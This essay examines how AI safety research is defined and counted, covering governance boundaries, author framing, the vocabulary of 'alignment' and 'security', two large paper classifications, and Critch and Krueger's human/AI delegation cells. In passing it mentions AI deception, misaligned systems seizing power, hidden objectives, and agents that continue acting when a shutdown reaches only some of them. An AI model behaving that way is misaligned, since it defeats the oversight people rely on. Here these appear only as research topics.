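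"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" places its field within AI governance and distinguishes it from AI safety because it does not aim to improve the safety of AI systems directly. The paper acknowledges that the two fields overlap in places, and the overlap is considerable. Its list includes machine unlearning, reliable evaluations, tests of interacting agents, and models that resist harmful modification, all of which many safety researchers would claim for their own field. The paper includes a safety measure only if it also supports governance. The same unlearning method could therefore count as safety research when a developer uses it to remove dangerous knowledge, and as technical governance when a regulator requires it.

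Technical governance is a useful category for describing research but an awkward one for counting it, because coders who have to choose between safety and technical governance will put similar papers in different categories depending on how the authors present them. It would be better to let a study belong to both.

### Four hard examples

Suppose two countries sign a treaty that limits the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Inspectors would need to tell whether a data centre is training a model, running one, or doing something unrelated. Reuel and colleagues note that cloud companies already collect general data on their customers' computing jobs, and ask whether that data is enough to classify the jobs without revealing private information. A customer who wanted to cheat could add misleading activity or split one job across several accounts.

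A solution would not itself make any model safer, so ETO would probably exclude the research. But it would help with a structural risk quite directly, because each country could hold back with less fear that the other was secretly racing ahead. The work is also as technical as most research on monitoring. The narrow boundary seems to exclude this study because of who would use the result, even though its methods would fit easily into a technical safety project.

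Standards for evaluations are easier to include. ETO counts testing and evaluating AI systems in the settings where people use them as safety research, so a study of how to make such tests reliable should qualify. A study of who should set the standards is closer to policy. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to supervise them, partly to keep audits from becoming a formality. Whether a coder counts these proposals as safety research depends on whether the coder focuses on the audited model or the auditors' incentives.

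Research on incident reporting could also be counted as safety research or left out. A researcher who analyses reports to find out why a type of system fails is doing something close to ordinary safety engineering. Another might study how quickly the law should require companies to report, or whether fear of bad publicity makes them hide incidents. ETO's rule on contextual interventions could include the second project, since reports may lead to safer use, but its rule on public policy makes that less likely. Coders will probably disagree about such cases unless they have an explicit instruction.

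The last example is an analysis of two companies that cut back on testing because each fears the other will release a product first. It is the clearest case of structural risk among the four. A narrow boundary also excludes it most clearly, because it concerns the companies' incentives and leads to no change in either system. Reuel and colleagues place race dynamics among the social and political challenges of governance, outside their technical field, although they add that a race might create a need for technical security measures. Juric and colleagues would include the analysis, since their list of surveys on AI policy has an article about the race for artificial general intelligence.

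The table shows how the three schemes would probably treat each example. Reuel and colleagues placed computing checks, evaluations and race dynamics in their own scheme. All other entries are inferences from the definitions.

| Research | Juric and colleagues | ETO | Reuel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking computing use under a treaty | Safety, probably as policy | Probably excluded | Technical governance |
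| Making evaluations more reliable | Technical safety | Included | Technical governance |
| Rules for reporting incidents | Safety, as policy | Unclear | Governance, with some technical parts |
| Analysis of racing between companies | Safety, as policy | Probably excluded | Governance, but not technical |

### What the boundary does to a count

Defining safety research to exclude governance removes much of the work on structural risk, because many of the remedies for that risk are institutional. Suppose a collection has 200 technical studies, 10 of which address structural risk, and 50 governance studies, 30 of which do. Structural risk accounts for 5 per cent of the collection (10 of 200) without the governance studies and 16 per cent (40 of 250) with them, even though each study is classified the same way in both cases.

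Treating all governance research as structural would overcorrect. A law that restricts access to a model with dangerous biological knowledge mainly addresses misuse, and an audit for hidden objectives mainly addresses misalignment. In the invented collection, counting all 50 governance studies as structural would raise the structural share to 60 out of 250, or 24 per cent, which is too high by half.

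Coders can avoid both errors by recording the threat a study addresses separately from the kind of remedy it offers, which may be technical, institutional or both. The 5 per cent figure then describes technical research, and the 16 per cent figure describes the whole collection. Someone who believes that safety researchers neglect structural risk could reasonably cite the 5 per cent figure as evidence about engineers and computer scientists. To extend the claim to everyone who works on AI risk, they would need a count that also covers the journals and policy institutes where governance researchers publish.

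## What authors' labels show and how they change

Anyone who sorts thousands of papers by threat model will probably read only titles and abstracts, so the result depends on how authors describe their own work. Of the safety papers in Silva's collection, 37 per cent described no harm, and only 11 per cent had even one sentence mentioning harm to people or social groups. Abstracts that did name a problem mostly described what a model does, in words such as "harmful", "attacks" and "jailbreak". A coder can guess that a paper on jailbreaks concerns misuse, but will find it much harder to guess which threat a paper on how models store facts is meant to address if the authors never say why they studied the question.

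When an abstract does name a risk, it may not be the one that worried the authors most.

### Writing for reviewers, funders and employers

Researchers may describe their work to suit the reviewers who judge it, the funders who pay for it and the employers who must approve its publication. Someone who studies deception in language models because she fears that a misaligned system will seize power might present her method as a way to catch chatbots that mislead customers, if she expects reviewers to find her real concern far-fetched. Another researcher might make image classifiers slightly more accurate and call it safety work because safety is fashionable. Silva put general improvements in reliability in a separate class to keep papers of this second kind out of the safety total. It is hard to know how common either practice is, since coders see only the reasons that authors choose to give.

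There is better evidence that some kinds of work are easier to publish. IAPS noted that interpretability suits academics because it lends itself to papers and doesn't require the largest models. In Silva's collection, 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, compared with 69 per cent of ethics papers, and only about 1 per cent studied people. Someone submitting to the same conferences therefore has a reason to describe a problem as something a benchmark can measure. That is easy for jailbreaks but hard for competition between companies, which may be one reason few conference papers are labelled as work on structural risk.

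Employers may influence the wording too. AI companies publish policies that list the dangerous capabilities that would trigger extra safeguards, and most focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva argues that these policies determine which evaluations get built, and that the evaluations affect which research can get funded and published. If a company's researchers have a test that could reveal several dangers, they have a reason to describe it as a test for one on the list.

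Sometimes a research partner asks scientists to change their wording. In early March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent a revised agreement to scientists who worked with its AI Safety Institute. NIST told them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. A team could comply by deleting the phrases without changing its experiments. A keyword search would then show a drop in safety research that had not happened.

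Labels can also depend on the community that authors write for. Several papers in Silva's collection found that toxicity filters and similar safety measures harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English, but described this harm in ethics terms. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in safety terms, alone or alongside ethics terms. A count of safety research can therefore omit research on how safety measures fail.

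### The meaning of "alignment"

In 2020, Critch tried to separate several terms that writers on blogs such as LessWrong often used as near-synonyms. He used "AI safety" to mean getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, from car crashes to human extinction, and "existential safety" to mean the extreme case. "Alignment" meant getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants, or at least to try. He saw that the term "AI safety" could help build a coalition, because nearly everyone can agree with it, but he warned people not to assume that it would always mean existential safety.

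Critch also thought the narrow meaning of "alignment" was relatively unlikely to drift, since it matches the everyday sense of the word. Some people used the term more broadly, to mean making sure that society develops and uses AI in line with human values. He considered that an important goal that deserved a name, but thought this use of "alignment" was unlikely to last in technical discussion outside "a relatively cloistered community".

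*The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) found that researchers were aligning AI with many different things, including people's wants, intentions, goals, standards and idealised preferences. Some used "alignment" to mean avoiding suffering or reducing existential risk. Wants, intentions and goals fit the narrow meaning well enough, but the others don't. The paper compared "alignment" to a placeholder for an aim that few people object to but that has no shared definition.

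Dönmez and Falenska (2026) provide the best measurement in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*. They started with 37,260 abstracts from 2022 to 2025 in the main archive of research on language technology, and kept the 1,089 that contained at least two keywords, such as "alignment", "value" or "moral". They then removed clusters of papers on unrelated topics, such as medical text, which left 790. Three annotators read these titles and abstracts and judged that 497 were about alignment, so more than a third of the papers that had passed both automatic filters were about something else.

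Dönmez and Falenska examined 281 of the 497 more closely, choosing papers about text that dealt with socially desirable behaviour. The annotators recorded what each paper was trying to align, and their most common label was "underspecified". A separate computer analysis grouped the same papers by the wording of their abstracts:

| What the papers treat as alignment | Papers |
|---|---|
| Optimising a model for human preferences | 75 |
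| Matching values, morals or cultural norms | 66 |
| Measuring and reducing bias | 45 |
| Keeping a model within safety constraints | 32 |
| Adapting a model to individual users | 25 |
| Carrying alignment over to other languages | 21 |
| Staying factual and consistent in dialogue | 17 |

The first and fifth groups, with 100 papers between them, are fairly close to Critch's narrow meaning. The groups on values and on bias, with 111, are closer to the broad one. He seems to have been right that the narrow meaning would survive, but too pessimistic about the broad one, at least in language research. However, Dönmez and Falenska selected these papers for their social focus, which favours the broad meaning. They also had no comparable figures for 2020, so their review shows how varied the uses are now but not how much they have changed.

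The word "alignment" in an abstract is poor evidence that a paper addresses misalignment. Counting all 281 papers as misalignment research would mean including work on racial stereotypes and on chatbots that contradict themselves.

Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of how often papers use "AI safety", "alignment" and "AI security", which would make these changes easier to follow. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) charted the papers it reviewed by year and found that publication began in earnest around 2015 and has generally grown since. That chart covers only selected papers on one topic, and their number could rise even if authors didn't use the term "alignment" more often.

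Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh scored the vocabulary of the safety papers they reviewed, favouring words that were both frequent and distinctive. "Robust", "control", "agent" and "explore" were among the most prominent. Many of the papers were about safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error while avoiding dangerous actions. The analysis pooled all years, so it can't show a trend, but it suggests that a search based on recent terms such as "jailbreak" and "guardrail" would miss much of the older work.

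### From "safety" to "security"

Official bodies have changed their names on known dates, which makes their labels easier to follow:

| Date | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
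| 2026 | NIST's AI Safety Consortium | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium |

The British institute changed its name after an AI summit in Paris where the US vice-president, JD Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). The UK government announced the new name in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which linked it to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all forms of misuse. The release also said that the institute would get a team for criminal misuse and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

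In the same release, however, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2025), Kyle cited a warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, so misalignment was still within the institute's scope. Someone who inferred its threat model from the new name and the first announcement would probably conclude that it had dropped misalignment to focus on misuse.

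The American change came with stronger criticism of earlier policy. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The renamed centre was to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That phrase probably favours work on misuse over work on catastrophic misalignment, because catastrophic misalignment is hard to demonstrate before it happens.

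Yet the American centre's testing seems to have changed less than its name. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with the centre who said it still tests the most capable models, as it did under the Biden administration. It also has a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who had replied to Critch's post. In November 2026, the ABC News headline *Staff at the US center for AI safety* still used the abandoned word "safety" for the centre.

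NIST's consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, changed its scope but kept some of its earlier work. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, one of its six new task groups covers risks and impacts, and another covers bias and other limitations of generative tools. The consortium therefore still covers bias, although NIST had told its partners a year earlier to remove "AI fairness" from their objectives.

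The international network's new name contains neither "safety" nor "security". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects the group's interest in the science of measurement. Measurement is a method, so the new name does not indicate a threat model.

If researchers follow governments and replace "safety" with "security", counts of AI safety research may miss some of their papers. In computing, "security" has long meant protection from attackers. Roytburg and Miller told their language model that protecting a system from traditional cybersecurity threats was not AI safety. A model following that instruction might leave out a paper on dangerous capabilities because its authors called the subject "security".

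### Two classifications of the same papers

Comparing two large studies of overlapping conferences is the best available test of how much a safety label depends on the definition. Roytburg and Miller studied whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including workshop papers and demonstrations, and kept those with at least one of their safety or ethics keywords. Some safety keywords were specific, such as "reward hacking", but others, such as "testing" and "validation", could appear in almost any machine learning paper.

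Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 225 papers, a third of them on safety, a third on ethics and a third on neither. The safety keywords found 91 per cent of the safety papers, with a false-positive rate of 41 per cent. The ethics keywords found 80 per cent of the ethics papers, with a false-positive rate of 56 per cent. These results may overstate how well the keywords work, because the safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys used to write them.

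The keywords left 11,831 papers, and Roytburg and Miller used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each one's main contribution from its title and abstract. They defined AI safety in the instructions as the technical challenge of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and well behaved. The model kept 6,442 papers. Of the 120 decisions the two annotators checked, one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

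None of those 120 decisions came from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The model kept 602 of the 613 ICLR papers that had passed the keyword filter, but only 1,038 of the 1,970 from NeurIPS. The two conferences publish much the same kind of research, so one of the filters may have worked differently on them.

Silva asked which harms safety and ethics researchers study, and had a language model assign each paper to one of four classes:

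- **Safety:** aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe.
- **Ethics:** harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable.
- **Reliability and explainability:** robustness, uncertainty and explanations for narrow or already deployed models.
- **General machine learning:** everything else.

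Written rules covered common borderline cases. Defending a narrow image classifier against attacks counted as reliability, for example, but defending a language model counted as safety. Work on social bias in a language model counted as ethics unless the authors studied it mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. Interpretability work that gave general insight into how models reason counted as safety, even if the experiments used toy models.

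The first pass kept 3,172 safety papers and 5,202 ethics papers, including doubtful ones. In the second pass, a related model scored how central safety or ethics was to each paper, from 1 for a side note to 3 for the main goal. Silva dropped the papers that scored 1, leaving 2,182 on safety and 4,226 on ethics.

Silva matched the papers in the two studies by title, conference and year. The table shows the results of Silva's first pass for the 4,317 matched papers.

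| Category in Roytburg and Miller | Papers | Safety | Ethics | Reliability and explainability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 9.6% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 81.1% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 18.3% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

Reliability accounts for 31.0 per cent of safety papers, which reflects Roytburg and Miller's broader definition of safety. Under that definition, a paper on keeping an image classifier accurate in fog can count as safety research.

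That difference in definition explains only part of the disagreement. Adding the reliability class to the safety class would raise the overlap to 58.3 per cent, but 32.1 per cent of the papers would still be labelled general machine learning. Silva says those papers use safety vocabulary in another sense. In conservative reinforcement learning, for example, a system avoids actions whose results it cannot estimate well. Researchers may want this to improve the system's score rather than to prevent harm. Either model may also have mislabelled some of these papers, and someone would have to read a sample to find out.

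The 9.6 per cent classified as ethics probably include papers on offensive or biased text. Roytburg and Miller gave their model an example of a safety paper, which presented a method for making language models less likely to produce harmful content. Under Silva's rule on social bias, the same paper would usually count as ethics if the harmful content were racist.

The two studies agree much better on ethics because they define it similarly. Both centre on bias, privacy and accountability, and neither restricts ethics to highly capable systems. The harm is also easier to find in the abstract, since 78 per cent of Silva's ethics papers mention harm to people or groups. Many ethics papers also appear at specialised conferences. At FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, 97 per cent of the matched papers fell into Silva's safety or ethics classes, compared with 37 per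 cent at NeurIPS.

Clearer keywords probably don't explain the agreement on ethics papers, because the ethics keywords produced more false positives than the safety ones in Roytburg and Miller's test. The agreement also doesn't make the ethics category suitable for every purpose. Both studies put at least some governance and regulation research under ethics, so a count of only their safety papers would miss some of the work on structural risk.

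The comparison also leaves out safety papers that Roytburg and Miller did not include. The percentages imply that only about 680 of the 3,172 papers in Silva's first safety pass are among the 4,317, partly because Roytburg and Miller did not have the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and another large conference, ICML. Their keywords probably also missed some papers. The two safety collections may therefore differ even more than the 27.3 per cent suggests.

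Silva also had a second language model, from a different company, repeat both passes on a sample. The weakest result was a kappa of 0.46, despite 85 per cent agreement, on whether safety or ethics was central enough to keep a paper. One of the study's authors read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed and sided with the original model on 29. This supports the original model's judgments, although the author read only titles and abstracts.

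This judgement was difficult because a paper on making chatbots more accurate might open by mentioning dangerous misuse and then never return to it. The coder has to decide whether the opening describes the purpose of the work or is there mainly to please reviewers. Keeping all 3,172 papers would have raised Silva's safety count by 45 per cent.

### New work or new wording

Under Silva's definition, safety research grew quickly, especially after 2023:

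| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers rose 38-fold, but their share of all papers rose only about 13-fold because the conferences nearly tripled in size. Ethics stayed at around 5 to 7 per cent of papers, and safety overtook it in 2025. To check whether the generous first pass explained the growth, Silva removed papers in which the concern was a side note and found the same pattern as before. But both versions use the same definition and abstracts, so this check can't show whether researchers were doing new work or describing similar work in new terms.

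Some of the work is certainly new, such as testing the safeguards of widely used chatbots, which became possible only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Silva found that safety research shifted from understanding models towards attacking and constraining language models, and linked this to the spread of chatbots. The steepest rise began after 2023, which fits that explanation.

Some researchers may have kept their methods and changed the system they study. For example, a team might have looked for ways to fool image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025. Silva's rules would classify the earlier work as reliability and the later work as safety. This is reasonable, since the later papers may be more useful against misuse, but the team then adds to the measured growth in safety research even though it was already doing similar work.

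The definition may also make the early figures look low. Silva based it mainly on company policies and research agendas from 2025 and applied it to every year, but many researchers in 2020 had a different agenda. Roytburg and Miller trace the technical side of the field to an influential 2016 list of problems, which included safe exploration and coping with unfamiliar data. Silva classifies work on those problems in narrow systems as reliability or general machine learning. The 13-fold rise therefore partly reflects a shift by researchers towards the idea of safety dominant in 2025.

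Surveys have the same difficulty. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68 per cent of the machine-learning researchers surveyed wanted the field to give AI safety higher priority, up from 47 per cent in a similar survey in 2016. The paper warned that the two surveys' different definitions of AI safety might explain the change. The 2021 definition was broad and included making systems "more trustworthy", a goal few people would oppose.

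Changes in the neighbouring class, reliability research, can help separate the explanations. Suppose that reliability fell from 8 to 2.5 per cent of papers while safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent. Their combined share would have risen only from 8.5 to 8.9 per cent, which would suggest that most of the growth in safety came from work that used to count as reliability. If reliability had stayed at 8 per cent, the combined share would have risen to 14.4 per cent, and most of the growth in safety would probably be new work. These reliability figures are invented, but Silva plans to release the labels needed to calculate the real ones.

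That test would miss authors who had only added safety language to general machine-learning papers. To find them, someone could rewrite a sample of abstracts from 2020 and 2025 in neutral terms, keeping the description of the method and experiments, and run the classifier again. If many more papers from 2025 than from 2020 lost their safety label, wording would explain part of the rise. The rewriting would need care, because removing the word "jailbreak" from a paper about jailbreaks also removes its subject.

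It would be slower but more informative for coders to classify each paper by what its experiments test, without seeing the abstract or introduction, and compare the result with the authors' label. They could also look up what each 2025 safety paper's authors were publishing in 2020. This would help distinguish researchers who have changed their work, such as a former image recognition specialist who now tests models for deception, from those who run the same robustness tests under a new heading.

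Until someone runs such tests, the best guess is that much of the rise is real, because so many of the systems and attacks are new. But the 13-fold increase in the share of papers probably overstates the growth in effort to make AI safe, especially if ordinary robustness work counts as part of that effort.

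## Sorting research by numbers of humans and AI systems

Authors' labels are an uncertain guide to threat models, so a coder might prefer to sort studies by something more visible, such as how many people and AI systems each one involves. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) arranges technical research this way to show how it might help prevent human extinction. The scheme seems well suited to the debate about neglect because it has separate categories for research on many interacting AI systems. But a study's category depends on which people and systems the coder counts, and on whether the coder looks at the experiment or the finished product.

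### Four kinds of delegation

Critch and Krueger describe the relationship between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people want something done and hand the task to a machine. They distinguish four cases, and always put the number of humans first:

- **Single/single:** one person delegates to one AI system, for example by asking an assistant to book a flight.
- **Single/multi:** one person or firm delegates to several systems, such as a fleet of delivery robots.
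- **Multi/single:** several people or institutions share one system, as when a committee oversees software that runs a power grid.
- **Multi/multi:** several people delegate to several systems, as when self-driving cars from different makers carry their passengers along the same road.

Counting either humans or AI systems takes some interpretation. An institution can count as a single human if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person, but Critch and Krueger leave open when that is so. They count a unit as a separate AI system if the connections among its own sensors, processors and actuators are much faster than its connections to other units, which they call operational separation. Two robots that exchange short radio messages are therefore two systems, while two processors inside one robot are part of the same system. By this test, a language model that starts five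 copies of itself and sends them written instructions is probably several systems, although the customer sees a single product.

Each of the four cells has three parts, for three abilities that people need when they delegate. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is telling it what to do. Control is keeping or regaining command when comprehension and instruction fail, for instance by unplugging the machine. Critch and Krueger's 29 research directions are spread over the cells as follows:

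| | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Critch and Krueger list no research directions for helping one owner control many systems, but they describe real dangers there that a count of directions would miss. It may be safe to shut down any one agent but not all of them at once, just as a hospital can cope if one doctor calls in sick but not if they all do. If a shutdown command reaches only some of the agents, the rest may continue actions that were safe only while the others were working, like pilots who take off during a strike by air traffic controllers. Critch and Krueger could not name a concrete line of research on these problems beyond applying single/single methods to each agent, so they left that task to their readers.

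### From one system to many

Critch and Krueger expect single/single situations not to last. According to their "multiplicity thesis", soon after one person can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, others will have reasons to share or copy it. Outsiders will want some control over such an influential system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it, both of which add human stakeholders. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories will try to reproduce the system's capabilities, which adds AI systems. A method designed for one user and one AI system could then end up operating among many of both, in untested conditions.

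People might handle this with ordinary institutions. Critch and Krueger mention the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Their less encouraging precedent is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. They do not predict which precedent AI will follow, but they think it wise to work on multi/multi problems before society urgently needs the solutions.

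They also claim that most technical research on catastrophic risk had been about single/single delegation. In support, they compare their report with five earlier research agendas and find that four did not directly address AI systems that serve several stakeholders. The comparison is useful evidence of what the field's planners had in mind, but it covers agendas rather than studies, and it considers only the number of humans, not the number of AI systems.

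### The rule of the earliest cell

Much research is useful in more than one cell. Critch and Krueger expect progress on single/single delegation to help with single/multi and multi/single delegation, and progress on those to help with multi/multi. Within a cell, they expect comprehension to help with instruction, and both to help with control. When a research direction would help in several places, they discuss it in the earliest one and leave readers to infer its later uses.

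Critch and Krueger place transparency research, for example, under single/single comprehension, but they also expect it to help people read the messages that AI systems send each other, a single/multi problem. It could also help a committee find out whether the system it oversees has worked out what the members said in private, a multi/single problem. Anyone who classified the research by copying their placement would record only the single/single use.

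The rule explains some of the low numbers in the table. Multi/single comprehension has only one direction, although most of the five directions in single/single comprehension would also apply to it. Critch and Krueger point out that methods that help one user understand a system can usually help many users, so the only remaining problem they found was the committee's need for privacy.

The rule also puts some research on interaction in cells where few people would look for it. One direction applies game theory to players that can partly or fully inspect each other's reasoning, as when one program reads another's source code. Critch and Krueger put it under single/single control because the simplest case is one person facing one transparent machine. Another direction studies the relationships that form between AI systems. It is in single/multi, even though one of its motivating examples is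 a war between systems built by rival teams, which involves at least two stakeholders.

Some research has no earliest cell, because single/multi and multi/single both come after single/single and before multi/multi, but neither comes before the other. For example, a voting procedure could combine the recommendations of several AI systems for one owner, or the wishes of several owners for one AI system. It has no obvious use with one owner and one AI system, so a coder can't use the rule to choose between the two cells.

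### Cells without humans

Five months later, in his November 2020 post on research areas and existential safety, Critch rated ten established fields and gave each a label of the same form, based on "the simplest human/AI social structure it applies to". The earlier report's rule was similar, but was based on the first place where the research would help. He also added two cells, zero/single and zero/multi, for work that need not involve any people.

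The two texts classify different things, since one lists directions that research might take and the other lists existing fields. But they cite many of the same papers, so it is possible to compare where similar work ends up:

| Research | Critch and Krueger | Critch |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Single/single | Single/single |
| Learning a person's preferences | Single/single | Single/single |
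| Recognising unfamiliar inputs | Single/single | Zero/single |
| Training several agents together | Single/multi | Zero/multi |
| Preventing discrimination by algorithms | Multi/single | Multi/single |
| Cooperation between programs that read each other's code | Single/single and multi/multi | Zero/single |

The last row concerns a 2019 paper in which Critch proved that programs can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each can read the other's code and prove things about what it will do. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Critch and Krueger cite the result under single/single control and again under multi/multi control, where they look for arrangements in which AI systems have no reason to replace people. In the later post, the result belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents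 are and how they decide, and that whole field is zero/single. One theorem about two programs therefore appears in three cells, two of which are for a single AI system.

Adding cells without humans also changed how research appeared to be distributed. Single/multi had eight of the 29 directions in the earlier report, but none of the ten fields in Critch's table. Researchers were still studying groups of agents, but Critch had placed multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn by trial and error while they interact, in a cell that assumes no human owner.

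The simplest setting for a research field can differ from the setting where it is most valuable. Critch labelled interpretability single/single, but he thought its most important use might be between institutions. Organisations that depend heavily on AI could become so opaque to one another that they can no longer cooperate, and interpretable systems would help prevent this. He also labelled research on avoiding side effects single/single. Yet he considered preventing harm to outsiders a more important application than preventing accidents that affect the user, and he thought harm from the interaction of several parties was the hardest kind to avoid.

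Computational social choice is multi/single in his table because it starts from many people's preferences. But he argues for the field on the grounds that algorithms will have to help govern a society full of other algorithms, because events will move too fast for people to monitor. A count of the research that prepares for a world of many AI systems should probably include some work from all three of these fields, but counting by label would exclude it.

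Sammy Martin, a reader of the post, found a similar problem in his own research on learning agents that vote repeatedly. He asked whether the search for a voting mechanism that gets such agents to cooperate was also social choice research. The answer affected its priority, since Critch had scored multi-agent reinforcement learning two out of ten for helpfulness to existential safety and computational social choice seven. The classification depends on what the researcher hopes to learn from the agents. Martin's work is zero/multi if they are simply machines that have to cooperate, but multi/single if they stand in for citizens and the aim is to learn how a society should make decisions.

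### Five examples under three rules

Someone classifying research with these cells could count the people and AI systems in at least three ways. They could find the smallest number of each with which the research makes sense, as Critch did. They could also count those in the experiment, leaving out the researchers, or those who would be involved once the result is in ordinary use.

The table applies each rule to five kinds of research. Copies of one model count as a single system unless they interact. The codes are inferences from the definitions, and other coders could defend different ones.

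| Research | Simplest structure | Structure in the experiment | Structure in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between two AI systems before one judge | Single/multi | Single/multi | Multi/multi |
| Training a model on many people's ratings | Single/single | Multi/single | Multi/single |
| Interpretability | Single/single | Zero/single | Multi/single |
| A chatbot with millions of users | Single/single | Single/single | Multi/single |
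| Bargaining agents | Zero/multi | Zero/multi | Multi/multi |

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right, even if that person knows less than either system. A debate needs one person and two AI systems, so its simplest structure is single/multi. But Critch and Krueger might well have placed it in single/single, where they put AI-assisted deliberation, because a debate likewise helps one person check what an AI system recommends. A company might also offer debates to many customers, which would make the structure multi/multi.

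Training on ratings usually means asking people to compare a model's answers, then adjusting the model to produce the kind they prefer. This could be done with one rater, so Critch treats preference learning as single/single. Most experiments have many raters, which suggests multi/single. But if the raters are employees who follow a company's written guidelines, the company is arguably the only stakeholder, which would make the experiment single/single. An experiment would be more clearly multi/single if the raters disagreed about values and the researchers studied how to treat them all fairly, instead of averaging out their disagreements.

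Interpretability researchers often examine a model that nobody is using at the time, so the experiment has no human participants. Much other safety research has none either. Hardly any of the safety papers in Silva's collection studied people, so a strict count of experimental participants would put most of them in the zero-human cells. That count would describe the experiments accurately, but readers could learn little from it about whom the research is supposed to protect.

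The chatbot looks simple in its experiment because researchers usually test one conversation at a time. Its scale appears only in deployment, where even a tiny failure rate can matter. Critch gives a calculation for a million AI operations, such as a million occasions on which someone delegates a task. Suppose that each operation is safe with probability p, and that failures are independent. To be just 55 per cent sure that all of them are safe, we need

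p^1,000,000 = 0.55, so p ≈ 0.9999994

or about 99.99994 per cent certainty about each one. Copies of one chatbot tend to share the same flaws, so their failures would not really be independent, and a single undiscovered flaw could appear in a great many conversations at once.

Bargaining agents can negotiate in a simulation with no human participants, where the researcher gives each agent a score to maximise. But in ordinary use, the agents would represent different buyers and sellers.

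None of the five examples is multi/multi by its simplest structure or by its experiment, but two are multi/multi in deployment. If every running copy of a model counted as a separate system, all five would be multi/multi in deployment. That fits the multiplicity thesis, the claim that successful single/single methods will soon be used among many people and many machines. But counting copies this way would not help someone measure neglect, because nobody can tell what researchers have left out from a category that contains everything.

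The experiment is again the easiest of the three to check. Coders have to guess at deployment, often for products that do not exist yet. Deployment is still the better basis for assessing whether research matches the world that AI companies are creating, provided coders state how they count copies of the same AI system.

### Whether a count by cell is fair to the scheme

Critch and Krueger used their placement rule to organise a long report, not to count research. This suited the report, because discussing transparency once, in the earliest cell, saved them from repeating it in several others. They say that they deliberately chose the 29 directions from varied areas of AI research and do not argue for any ranking of them. The 12 single/single directions make up 41 per cent of their list, but that figure does not measure how much of the field's work is single/single. But anyone who uses the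 cells to count studies also needs a placement rule, and this one will favour single/single whenever a study has several uses.

The rule also reflects a belief that work on the early cells helps with the later ones. If that belief is right, a small number of multi/multi studies need not mean that researchers have neglected the problem. In the comments on Critch's post, a reader called Nisan suggested that once researchers can build an agent that does what one person wants, they might build one that helps two people draw up a contract within limits set by a third. Paul Christiano argued that firms and governments could use single/single methods much as individuals would, and that AI systems representing different people could take part in markets and democracies.

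Vanessa Kosoy doubted that this would be enough to give everyone a fair say. If a society relied on a few AI systems designed for single users, someone would still have to decide how to combine everyone's wishes, and whoever gained control of the interface would have enormous power. With several systems, researchers would also need to make sure the systems cooperated well. She thought capable systems might do this automatically, but did not think anyone could count on it.

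Critch went further in his replies, arguing that giving every person a more capable and obedient agent would not automatically make society healthier and might hasten a destructive outcome. In his view, AI systems also need to fit into society, which requires them to be transparent and visibly fair to people other than their users. The earlier report makes a related distinction between the benefits of research and those of deployment. A single/single breakthrough can help researchers who study multi/multi problems but still cause harm if companies release products based on it before those researchers catch up.

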